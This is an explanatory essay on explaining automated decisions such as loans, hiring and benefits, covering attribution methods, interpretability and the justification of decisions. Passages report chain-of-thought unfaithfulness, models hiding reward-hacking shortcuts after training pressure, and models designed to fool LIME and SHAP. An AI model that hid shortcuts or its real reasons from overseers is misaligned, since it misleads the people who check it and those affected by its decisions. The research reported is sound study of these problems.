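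Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address this problem with a method for finding recourse, which is what a person can do to get a better decision next time, taking the present one as correct. The method needs both the lender's model and a causal model of the world, a set of equations for how a change in one input affects the others. In their example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. Under ordinary counterfactuals, he would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 would also bring his savings to $28,000, and he would just reach the threshold.

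A test of the method used real German credit data on 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. Actions taken straight from counterfactuals required on average 39% more total change than the causal method's actions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree, with each change measured relative to the range of that input. For one 32-year-old man, the recommendation from ordinary counterfactual search was in effect to wait six years, while the causal method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

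These savings depend on the causal equations being right, and Karimi and colleagues estimated theirs by fitting straight lines to the same data. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) acknowledges that the true equations are usually unknown and that using wrong ones can lead to recommendations that don't work. A lender using wrong equations could therefore give bad advice even if its counterfactuals were exact for its own model.

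A change that raises the score may not make repayment more likely. Staying in her flat for seven more years would raise the applicant's score, because the formula has a positive weight on years at the address, but it might do nothing for her ability to repay. The two may be correlated because people with secure jobs both move less and repay more. An attribution can support the claim that her recent move lowered her score, but none of these methods tests whether the move makes her more likely to default.

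### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

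Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had twenty inputs, and on news text most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that they did not know what to do.

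*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they share the same settings, including the baseline and the way they alter inputs. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match. The loan example supports this, because changing the baseline from the average applicant to a barely successful one removed the address from the explanation, though neither calculation was wrong. This defence of the methods works for an analyst who knows the settings, but an applicant who receives only a list of factors can't tell whether a different baseline would have produced a different list.

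Even a single method can give different attributions when the data is prepared differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared exact ages with age bands. The change moved SHAP's attribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times its ordinary sampling noise, depending on the test condition. However, at most 5.8% of predictions changed, and the ranking of the inputs barely moved. A statement of which factors mattered most would therefore have changed less than a statement of how much each one mattered.

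### Models built to fool the explainer

LIME and SHAP both question the model about people who do not exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, realised that a dishonest developer could exploit this. The artificial copies often look quite unlike real data, because the program alters each input without regard to the others. A developer can therefore train a detector to tell them apart, and build a model with two parts:

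- if the input looks like a real person, decide by race
- if it looks like an artificial copy, decide by something harmless

Slack and colleagues built models that hid their discrimination from explanation methods. They used COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants, crime data on 1,994 American communities, and data on 1,000 German loan applications, where the hidden factor was gender. On real cases, the models designed to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly discriminatory ones. Yet LIME ranked the harmless factor as most important in 100% of test cases for the first two datasets and 91% for the third. In one defendant's explanation, the coefficient for race was −0.42 for the openly discriminatory model and 0 for the disguised one.

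SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless factor, the attack removed the sensitive input from first place in 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of community cases and 85% of loan cases. The models built to fool SHAP also matched the original discriminatory decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases. The attack depends on a good detector, and a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

The experiment shows that an explanation that reveals no bias is poor evidence of an unbiased model when the model's owner has a reason to cheat. It does not show that any lender has cheated in this way. Later work has not solved the problem. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated the attack and found that a standard measure of explanation quality detected it in some cases but not others. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*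 (2026), cites a proof that owners can still hide bias even when all predictions are public, as long as the inspector relies on post-hoc explanations and does not examine the model itself.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even an attribution produced in good faith can mislead. Many people would take a large positive attribution for income to mean that more income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, this inference may be no better than a guess.

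Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. It must be complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the score and the baseline's average score. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties. Now suppose somebody uses the attribution to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be the rate of correct answers they can count on for models where it raises the score, and sensitivity the rate for models where it lowers it. Then

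specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The two rates can add up to at most 1, which is the sum a coin toss already gives. The reason is easiest to see with one input and one baseline person, where the attribution is the applicant's score minus the baseline person's. This fixes two points on the model's curve, but the curve can be either rising or falling at the applicant's point.

The theorem covers the worst case, so real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues found that for a family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they moved one input up and down. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing. LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better on simple tabular data,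 but on images no method beat chance by much.

The theorem does not apply to linear models. The invented lender's attributions are safe to use because anyone who knows the average applicant can recover the weights from them. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help learns more from seeing her score at a range of higher incomes than from an attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and suggests giving the whole group a single attribution.

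### Interventions inside the network

When a neural network runs, each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. Researchers can change these numbers and see how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a slightly different input that produces a different answer. The third run repeats the second input but replaces one activation with the value saved from the first run. If the answer moves back towards the first answer, that activation carries information the network needs for the task.

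With a loan model, an investigator could use two applicant files that differ only in nationality and look for where the difference starts to affect the score. This requires intervening on the model, because information can be present without being used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating the ability to read a property off the activations as evidence that the property controls the output.

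Large language models are harder to explain because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by training a "replacement model", which imitates the original using parts that are easier to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one with 30 million such parts, called features, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Their graph of the computation included a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

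The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the original model. Suppressing the features for Dallas made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made it answer "Sacramento". This is a causal account of a single output, and it is better tested than the explanation a user would get by asking the model. But the researchers report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

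People used to sort the features into meaningful groups by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model instead. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, and they then labelled 1,000 graphs automatically. Faster labelling makes it practical to examine many more outputs, but it can't correct a graph that misrepresents the original model.

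Other recent work has made the results look less certain. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured for one component includes its interactions with others, so it is not a fixed property of that component. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested how much researchers miss by patching one place at a time. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching two places together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible as patching one at a time. *Position* (2026), a critique of unstated assumptions in this field, adds that a patch may activate a pathway the network would not otherwise have used.

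The closest application to a high-stakes decision is in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested commercial and open language models on screening job candidates. When the models were given realistic details such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups, even with instructions to avoid bias. The researchers then found directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. The differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

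That is strong evidence that those internal directions affected decisions across the group, but it does not show whether race affected a particular rejected candidate's result. An employer with access to the model's internals could run her application with and without the edit and compare the answers. If the edit changed the rejection to an interview, that would show that something along those directions had made the difference, though it might be something merely correlated with race, such as the name of a college. If the answer stayed the same, race could still have affected it by a route the edit did not reach.

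## Reasons written by language models

An employer can ask a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to choose between two job applicants and explain the choice. The explanation may sound careful and official. In an example from *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a model judged which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It gave 74% to a 26-year-old woman who was good at solving problems and 26% to a compassionate 54-year-old man. An explanation of that choice would be *incomplete* if it left out the candidates' age or sex when these had affected the answer. It would be *unsound* if it credited the woman's problem-solving when that had made no difference.

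A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting which words should come next. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what caused the decision, so it isn't a reliable causal account until somebody has tested it. The text may list good grounds for the decision, but only a person or organisation can adopt them as a justification and answer for them. A manager does this by checking the reasons against both applications and signing the letter, but not by forwarding the text unread.

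### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test its faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a clue that points to a particular answer. If the clue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the clue. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, the reasoning mentioned the clue in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

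*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In those cases, the worst model's reasoning mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time and the best model's 89.9%. The average was 53.9% when the hint was a suggestion designed to invite agreement. These rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

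The people affected by a decision would usually see only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. In a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A company that keeps the reasoning and sends only the answer may therefore have better evidence about a refusal than the person it refused.

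Exam questions with planted clues are an artificial test, and other evidence is more favourable to models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour, and found that on average they do. It counted an explanation as highly misleading if every predicting model got the answer wrong after reading it. About 7% of explanations from leading models were highly misleading, compared with about 15% from two small models. Explanations of this quality could help a supervisor who monitors thousands of decisions, but they are less useful to an applicant who receives a single letter.

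Language models often justify rejecting an option by citing something it lacks, and this reason can be tested by adding the missing thing and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models that chose between encyclopedia entries. With three models and four options, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the entry already contained the supposedly missing fact.

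A language model can still misstate the reasons for a decision when it is given an explanation to put into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models turn the output of an explanation method into prose for people who had received an adverse decision. The two smallest models got the direction of a factor's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. Across all models, 86% of direction errors presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. For example, a lender's letter might give an applicant's long stay at one address as a reason for refusal when it had raised their score. In some cases the model seemed to follow its prior expectations, and in others it misstated the facts to fit the refusal.

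### What happens when training penalises the wording

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes get high scores by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. Developers might be tempted to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

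Google provided evidence of the danger in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on a new model, and the full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), analyses a small training run in which the penalty had reached the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

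The run was not part of any production model, and even at the end the reasoning still mentioned most shortcuts. But this kind of mistake has happened elsewhere. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its grader in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually makes reasoning less informative.

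Penalising only the final answer may not be safe either. In simple experiments in the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, models that were penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in their answers also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. An employer that trained a hiring model never to cite age in its rejection letters could lose the best written evidence that age still affected its decisions. The employer would then have to look for age discrimination in the decisions themselves, for instance by changing the ages on the applications and running them again.

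Some of a model's computation may never appear in its written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. As a model does more of its computation this way, its written reasoning can cover less of it.

### Whose reasons are they?

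An unfaithful explanation might still contain good reasons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a forum judges an actor by the account the actor gives, not by inner processes the forum can't observe, so they study the reasons that models write. They tested how easily a developer or user can change those reasons.

In one study, researchers trained two variants of each of three open models with 9 to 12 billion parameters. One variant learned rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a dataset built on Reddit discussions, and the other learned inverted, self-serving versions of those rules. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to tell a better-qualified candidate that they had lost a job because of favouritism. Two people sorted a sample of the models' stated reasons by type, without knowing which variant had written them.

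The original LLaMA model appealed to rules or safety in 40% of its reasons and to moral principles in another 40%. After training on the inverted rules, it appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85%. Instructions in the system prompt, the text that an operator puts before every conversation, could produce or cancel the same shift. A self-serving prompt raised the original model's share of self-interested reasons to 85%, and an honesty prompt made all of the retrained model's reasons moral. Each condition had only about 20 responses, so the percentages are rough. The effect also varied between models, and about 70% of the retrained Qwen model's reasons remained moral.

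The experiment shows that a model's reasons depend on choices made by whoever trained and prompted it, and those are the people a forum should question. It doesn't show that someone can attach any reason they like to the same decision, because the retrained models' decisions changed along with their reasons. The retrained models also stated their position more explicitly and consistently than the others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this makes a bad decision harder to contest, because readers can at least tell that something is wrong when an explanation is vague or contradictory.

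*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested whether models can defend their reasons under questioning. Nine models each gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. A judge model then identified the type of argument in each response and asked the critical questions that argumentation theory attaches to that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, and people settled disagreements about whether a defence had failed.

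Overall, 18.2% of the defences failed on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the failure rates of the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. In most failures, the model hedged, weakening its original claim when questioned. Models contradicted or abandoned their argument outright in only 2.1% of cases. Henselmans and colleagues concede that hedging can be the right response when an affected person raises a new consideration. Their dilemmas involved no such person, so the test may penalise a willingness to reconsider that people would want in an official.

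The study also compared the reasoning before each verdict with the justification presented afterwards. The earlier reasoning held up slightly better, by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two used different types of argument in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model, and the justifications appealed to consequences more often. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate, but nobody outside OpenAI could make this comparison for it because the company encrypts the model's reasoning.

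A high score on this test means that a model can argue well for its verdict, as a lawyer can for a decision someone else made. The score is weak evidence of what produced the verdict.

### When a person decides and a model explains

A benefits officer might refuse a claim and ask a language model to write the reasons. The model would then be explaining someone else's decision. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, addresses research that uses language models to account for human choices, but his argument applies to the officer too. He separates three achievements:

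- predicting what a person will decide
- writing a plausible rationale for the decision
- explaining the decision by identifying what actually generated or shaped it

A system can predict people's choices and give plausible reasons for them without identifying what caused them. It might use patterns in past cases to predict that someone will turn down a gamble, then attach a familiar reason. An accurate prediction doesn't show that the reason is correct, because different causes can lead to the same choice. The person may dislike risk, care more about losses than gains, or have overlooked part of the offer. Plausible wording doesn't show it either, since people can give convincing reasons even for choices they did not make.

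The best evidence Wang considers comes from models trained to write reasoning that helps predict human choices. Even if that reasoning faithfully describes the model's computation, the person may have decided in another way. Wang therefore wants researchers to state which cause they claim to have found and use a test suited to it. Wang also wants them to rule out the possibility that the system only predicts choices and narrates reasons for them, and to limit the claim to the people and tasks tested. For example, researchers could support a claim that time pressure caused the officer's refusals by varying the time allowed per case.

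Wang does not claim that language models can never meet this standard, and he accepts that their rationales can suggest explanations worth testing. The officer could also use a model's draft as a reminder of relevant rules, but she would have to correct it wherever it differed from her own grounds. Only she can say what those grounds were, and she may be wrong about them too.

### Deriving the decision with a solver

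Another approach is to have a separate program make the decision instead of the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a system that checks whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal conditions. A solver then makes the decision. Solvers are programs that determine whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

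Suppose an invented trial requires patients to be at least 18, to have stage IV cancer and to have a kidney-function reading of at least 60. A patient is 54 and has stage III cancer, and her record contains no kidney reading. The solver receives:

requirements: age ≥ 18 and stage = IV and kidney reading ≥ 60

patient: age = 54 and stage = III

VERDICT labels each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy on missing data, or unresolved. Here the kidney reading is unresolved, so the solver may choose any value that would help her qualify. No value makes her eligible, because her cancer stage cannot be both III and IV, so the decision is "ineligible". A second solver looks for the fewest patient facts that would have to change to make her eligible, and finds that changing the cancer stage is enough. The output contains the derivation, the assumption that her kidney reading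 is at least 60, and the condition that would reverse the decision. A language model puts this into words for a clinician, who can reject the assumption and run the case again.

The reversal condition is exact for the formal version of the case, because the solver derives it from the same rules as the decision. Language models that decided directly did much worse. When the researchers rewrote patient records to remove the stated obstacles, these models changed their decisions from ineligible to eligible in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the changes to the records valid, but faulty rewriting alone is unlikely to explain the lowest rates. The models also had trouble applying an explicit policy on missing data. Even with the most help, they reached the decision it required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

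Formalisation did not reduce accuracy. On 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best system that had GPT-4.1 decide directly. On a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT reached 83.8% with GPT-5-mini. One clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of one other system in 13 of 16 cases, and to those of another in 11 of 16. However, the patient records were synthetic, and a panel of language models supplied the correct answers for the first set.

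VERDICT's guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the language model misreads a kidney reading, the solver will reach the wrong decision through valid logic. Of the 59 disagreements with the official answers in the second set, 10 came from mistranslated text and 31 from different treatment of missing information. The researchers warn that a formal derivation may look authoritative even when it rests on such a mistake, and say that nobody should use the system to deny patients a clinician's review without human verification or appeal.

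The method suits decisions that apply written rules to facts that can be checked in a record. Trial eligibility is one example, and the researchers also mention loans and safe-driver discounts. Many welfare entitlements have the same form. The method is harder to use where the rule contains a term such as "suitable" or "reasonable", because someone must first decide what counts. Even clinical trials have some requirements that nobody can check from a patient's chart alone, and these caused three of the 59 disagreements. A parole board that has to judge whether a prisoner has changed could formalise the rule on minimum time served, but it would still have to make and defend the main judgment.

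## Why a complete causal account does not justify a decision

Suppose the invented lender publishes its whole formula, and the refused applicant recalculates her score. She does not need a stand-in model or a language model to explain the result, so neither can mislead her. She knows which changes to her data would have got her the loan, and that her single year at her address lowered her score, compared with the average applicant's, more than her income or her debts did. She has a complete causal account of how the model reached its result, but she can still ask whether the lender was right to refuse her.

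### What the formula leaves open

Years at an address has a positive weight because, in the lender's records, people who had stayed put longer repaid more often. The formula doesn't show why they did. Suppose that, among people with similar incomes and debts, 5% of those with secure jobs default and 20% of those with insecure jobs do, whether or not they have moved recently. If 60% of recent movers have insecure jobs, compared with 20% of everyone else, then 14% of recent movers default and only 8% of the others. Moving makes no difference to anyone's risk here, but a model without data on job security will still give recent movers worse scores. A recent mover with a secure job therefore gets a worse score than her own risk warrants.

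In a credit-scoring formula, time at an address could be a proxy for insecure work, renting, or recent arrival in the country. The formula might look the same in each case, but a penalty for insecure work is easier to defend than a penalty for being an immigrant. Finding out which it is requires studying the borrowers. Even if moving did cause defaults, perhaps because deposits and removal vans use up people's savings, an applicant could still object, as SCHUFA's critics did, that a move should not count against her.

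The reason for the 0.80 threshold is missing too. It might be financial. A lender that earns g on a repaid loan and loses L on a default breaks even when

p × g = (1 − p) × L, which gives p = L / (L + g)

A threshold of 0.80 therefore suits a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it lost only twice as much, the break-even point would be 0.667, and the applicant, whose unrounded probability is 0.668, would narrowly qualify. This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to her. If the model's estimates are right, about two in three people with her score would repay, and she can't tell from the formula who at the lender decided that turning them away was acceptable.

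Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas describe this gap in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) by distinguishing rules that people cannot follow from rules that people can follow but that make no intuitive sense. A clear description solves the first problem, but the second requires explaining why the rules are what they are, which may involve looking at how developers built the model. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, draws on their work and gives the example of a model that supposedly predicts people's politics from their faces. Intuition is an unreliable test of a rule because people may reject a real correlation that surprises them or accept an unfair one that is familiar. But people affected by a rule that makes no sense to them have good reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

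### Causes, motives and justifying reasons

"Why did you do that?" can be a request for several kinds of answer. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, distinguishes three:

- A *causal* explanation gives whatever brought the act about. Aruna failed to collect her friend from the airport because she was ill.
- An *intentional* explanation gives the agent's motivating reasons, the considerations that she took to favour the act and acted on.
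- A *normative* explanation gives the reasons that really do count in favour of the act.

A person's motive for doing something can fail to be a good reason for doing it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. This completely explains his behaviour but doesn't justify it, because he puts other people at risk to learn something that his doctor could have told him.

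In the loan case, the causes of the refusal are the formula, the applicant's data and the threshold. The people who set up the model have motives, although the model itself does not. A manager might have raised the threshold to 0.80 to make the year's losses look better before a bonus review. The threshold could still be justified, for example if riskier lending would endanger savers' deposits, even if the manager never thought of that. A well-meaning manager could also choose a needlessly strict threshold.

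Babic and colleagues conclude that explaining a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for making it ethically acceptable. To show that an explanation is insufficient, they imagine a simple and fully open algorithm for allocating donor organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can see why such a patient waits longer, and this gives them a reason to trust the algorithm less.

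Babic and colleagues think someone must instead be able to give an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms that the system is expected to distribute. For a kidney queue, that would mean discussing how badly each patient needs a transplant, how likely it is to succeed and how many years of good health it might add. It might also mean refusing to consider race, whatever the consequences. They leave open how to balance these considerations, and they doubt that anyone should hand the task to a machine. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already contrasted explainable AI with justifiable AI in a short 2022 essay. Babic and colleagues say she connects justifiable AI with judgment and with a society's normative systems, but gives little detail about how.

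In 2023 Babic and Cohen criticized explanation methods as a "bait and switch", and the later paper repeats the criticism. A patient called Tom asks why he is so low in the kidney queue. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to show him what caused the system's decision, but they give him an approximation that a program produced afterwards. Tom learns neither the system's actual basis for the decision nor a good reason for his place in the queue.

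Like Rudin's objection, this criticism applies to stand-in models but not to exact accounts such as the lender's published formula. Even an accurate account, though, can be given in reply to a question it doesn't answer. If the applicant asks whether her refusal was fair and the lender replies with her score breakdown, it has truthfully explained how she was scored without addressing whether the refusal was fair.

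### Giving a case proper consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", some about evidence and some practical. On this view, a lender can wrong an applicant by how it treats the case, not only by failing to explain itself. They argue that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, and that such violations are a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

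The duties about evidence concern accuracy, available evidence that the decision-maker ignores, and evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. All three could matter to the refused applicant. The lender's estimate might be inaccurate for people who have just moved. The lender might hold bank statements showing that she has paid her rent on time for ten years, but its formula doesn't use them. Or it might be using her address history as a proxy for her nationality. The practical duties concern, among other things, the rule that turns the evidence into a decision, which in her case is the threshold.

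A causal account can help her find out whether the lender has met these duties. The published formula shows that her rent payments did not affect the decision. Whether the lender should have considered them is a moral question, and the answer does not depend on whether she asked for an explanation.

### Explanations people can use to defend their interests

Vredenburgh gives explanation a larger role, arguing that people have a right to it. She understands a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives without placing an intolerable burden on anyone. For her, that interest is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent your interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning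 around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

This ability matters most in institutions that have authority over people and that people cannot realistically avoid. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

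People need different explanations for different parts of self-advocacy. To comment on a rule or dispute a decision, they need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh illustrates this with an American regulator's 2017 public consultation, held before it repealed its net neutrality rules. If the regulator had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known which considerations were relevant.

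Vredenburgh argues that people need causal explanations to plan ahead. She means the relevant rule together with general knowledge of what leads to the outcome the institution wants, such as what helps people repay their loans, not an account of how a model scored one person. Such explanations discourage gaming. For example, if a university ranking uses sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can climb the ranking by building a gym without making its students better off.

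Some people may be able to challenge a decision with only evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified. Each application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The friend's tip was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to make that complaint, but it might not have been enough for someone without legal training.

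An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that some employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the scores are doubtful evidence of it. If the employer has to state its reason for using the score, she can dispute that reason.

The reason an institution gives may still be a bad one. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* applies Vredenburgh's distinction between descriptive and normative explanations to Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin COMPAS case. A descriptive explanation might be that his criminal record put him in the high-risk group, and a normative one would add that a criminal record is a suitable indicator of reoffending. That added claim needs evidence that records predict reoffending and an argument that courts may sentence people on that basis. Vredenburgh deliberately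 asks for less than a full public justification. Her normative explanations give people what they need to dispute a decision, and they may succeed.

She also acknowledges that a short explanation may be too crude to be useful, that a detailed one may be too difficult to understand without an expert's help, and that writing a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. She proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana tried to automate decisions on welfare eligibility, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate". In the past they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call.

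This solution is weak for complex models because Vredenburgh would let institutions explain them with a simpler model that approximates the original. The faithfulness problem then returns, and she accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. She would therefore rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply when the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements. Some philosophers reject a right to an explanation, and *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases no such right exists.

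### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar argues that the main reason to demand explanations is that automated systems give some people power over others. On his view, this power is acceptable only if it meets three conditions. It must be used for good ends. It must also have procedural legitimacy, which means that the powerful follow known rules consistently and allow challenges. Finally, the powerful must have proper authority, the right to exercise that power, which comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it, usually through a democratic process.

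Lazar argues that neither condition can hold in secret. Suppose that a town decides to appoint 1,000 special constables to fine people for littering. A computer system picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. He may be one of the constables, but neither you nor any passer-by can tell, so it is doubtful that he has given you any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. He calls the missing condition *publicity*, which means that the community must be able to find out whether those in power are using it legitimately and with authority.

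Lenders and officials therefore owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individual applicant. They must be able to explain their decision systems when called on, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they don't have to explain every decision to everyone. If a public explanation would let people game a system, they can give it to the public's representatives instead.

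Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a simple causal account can explain much about a decision, but that justifying the decision takes other arguments. The system looked for welfare recipients whom the government had overpaid, and it estimated their fortnightly income by averaging their annual income over the year. A seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The system would average his annual income of 26,000 dollars and assume that he earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. It could then demand repayment of benefits that he had properly received when he had no income.

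Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had produced their own notice. Lazar makes a different point about the case, that the system was applying a rule it should not have been applying. The description of the method supports both complaints. The seasonal worker needs only his payslips to show that the calculation is wrong, but challenging the government's authority to use averages also requires appealing to the law.

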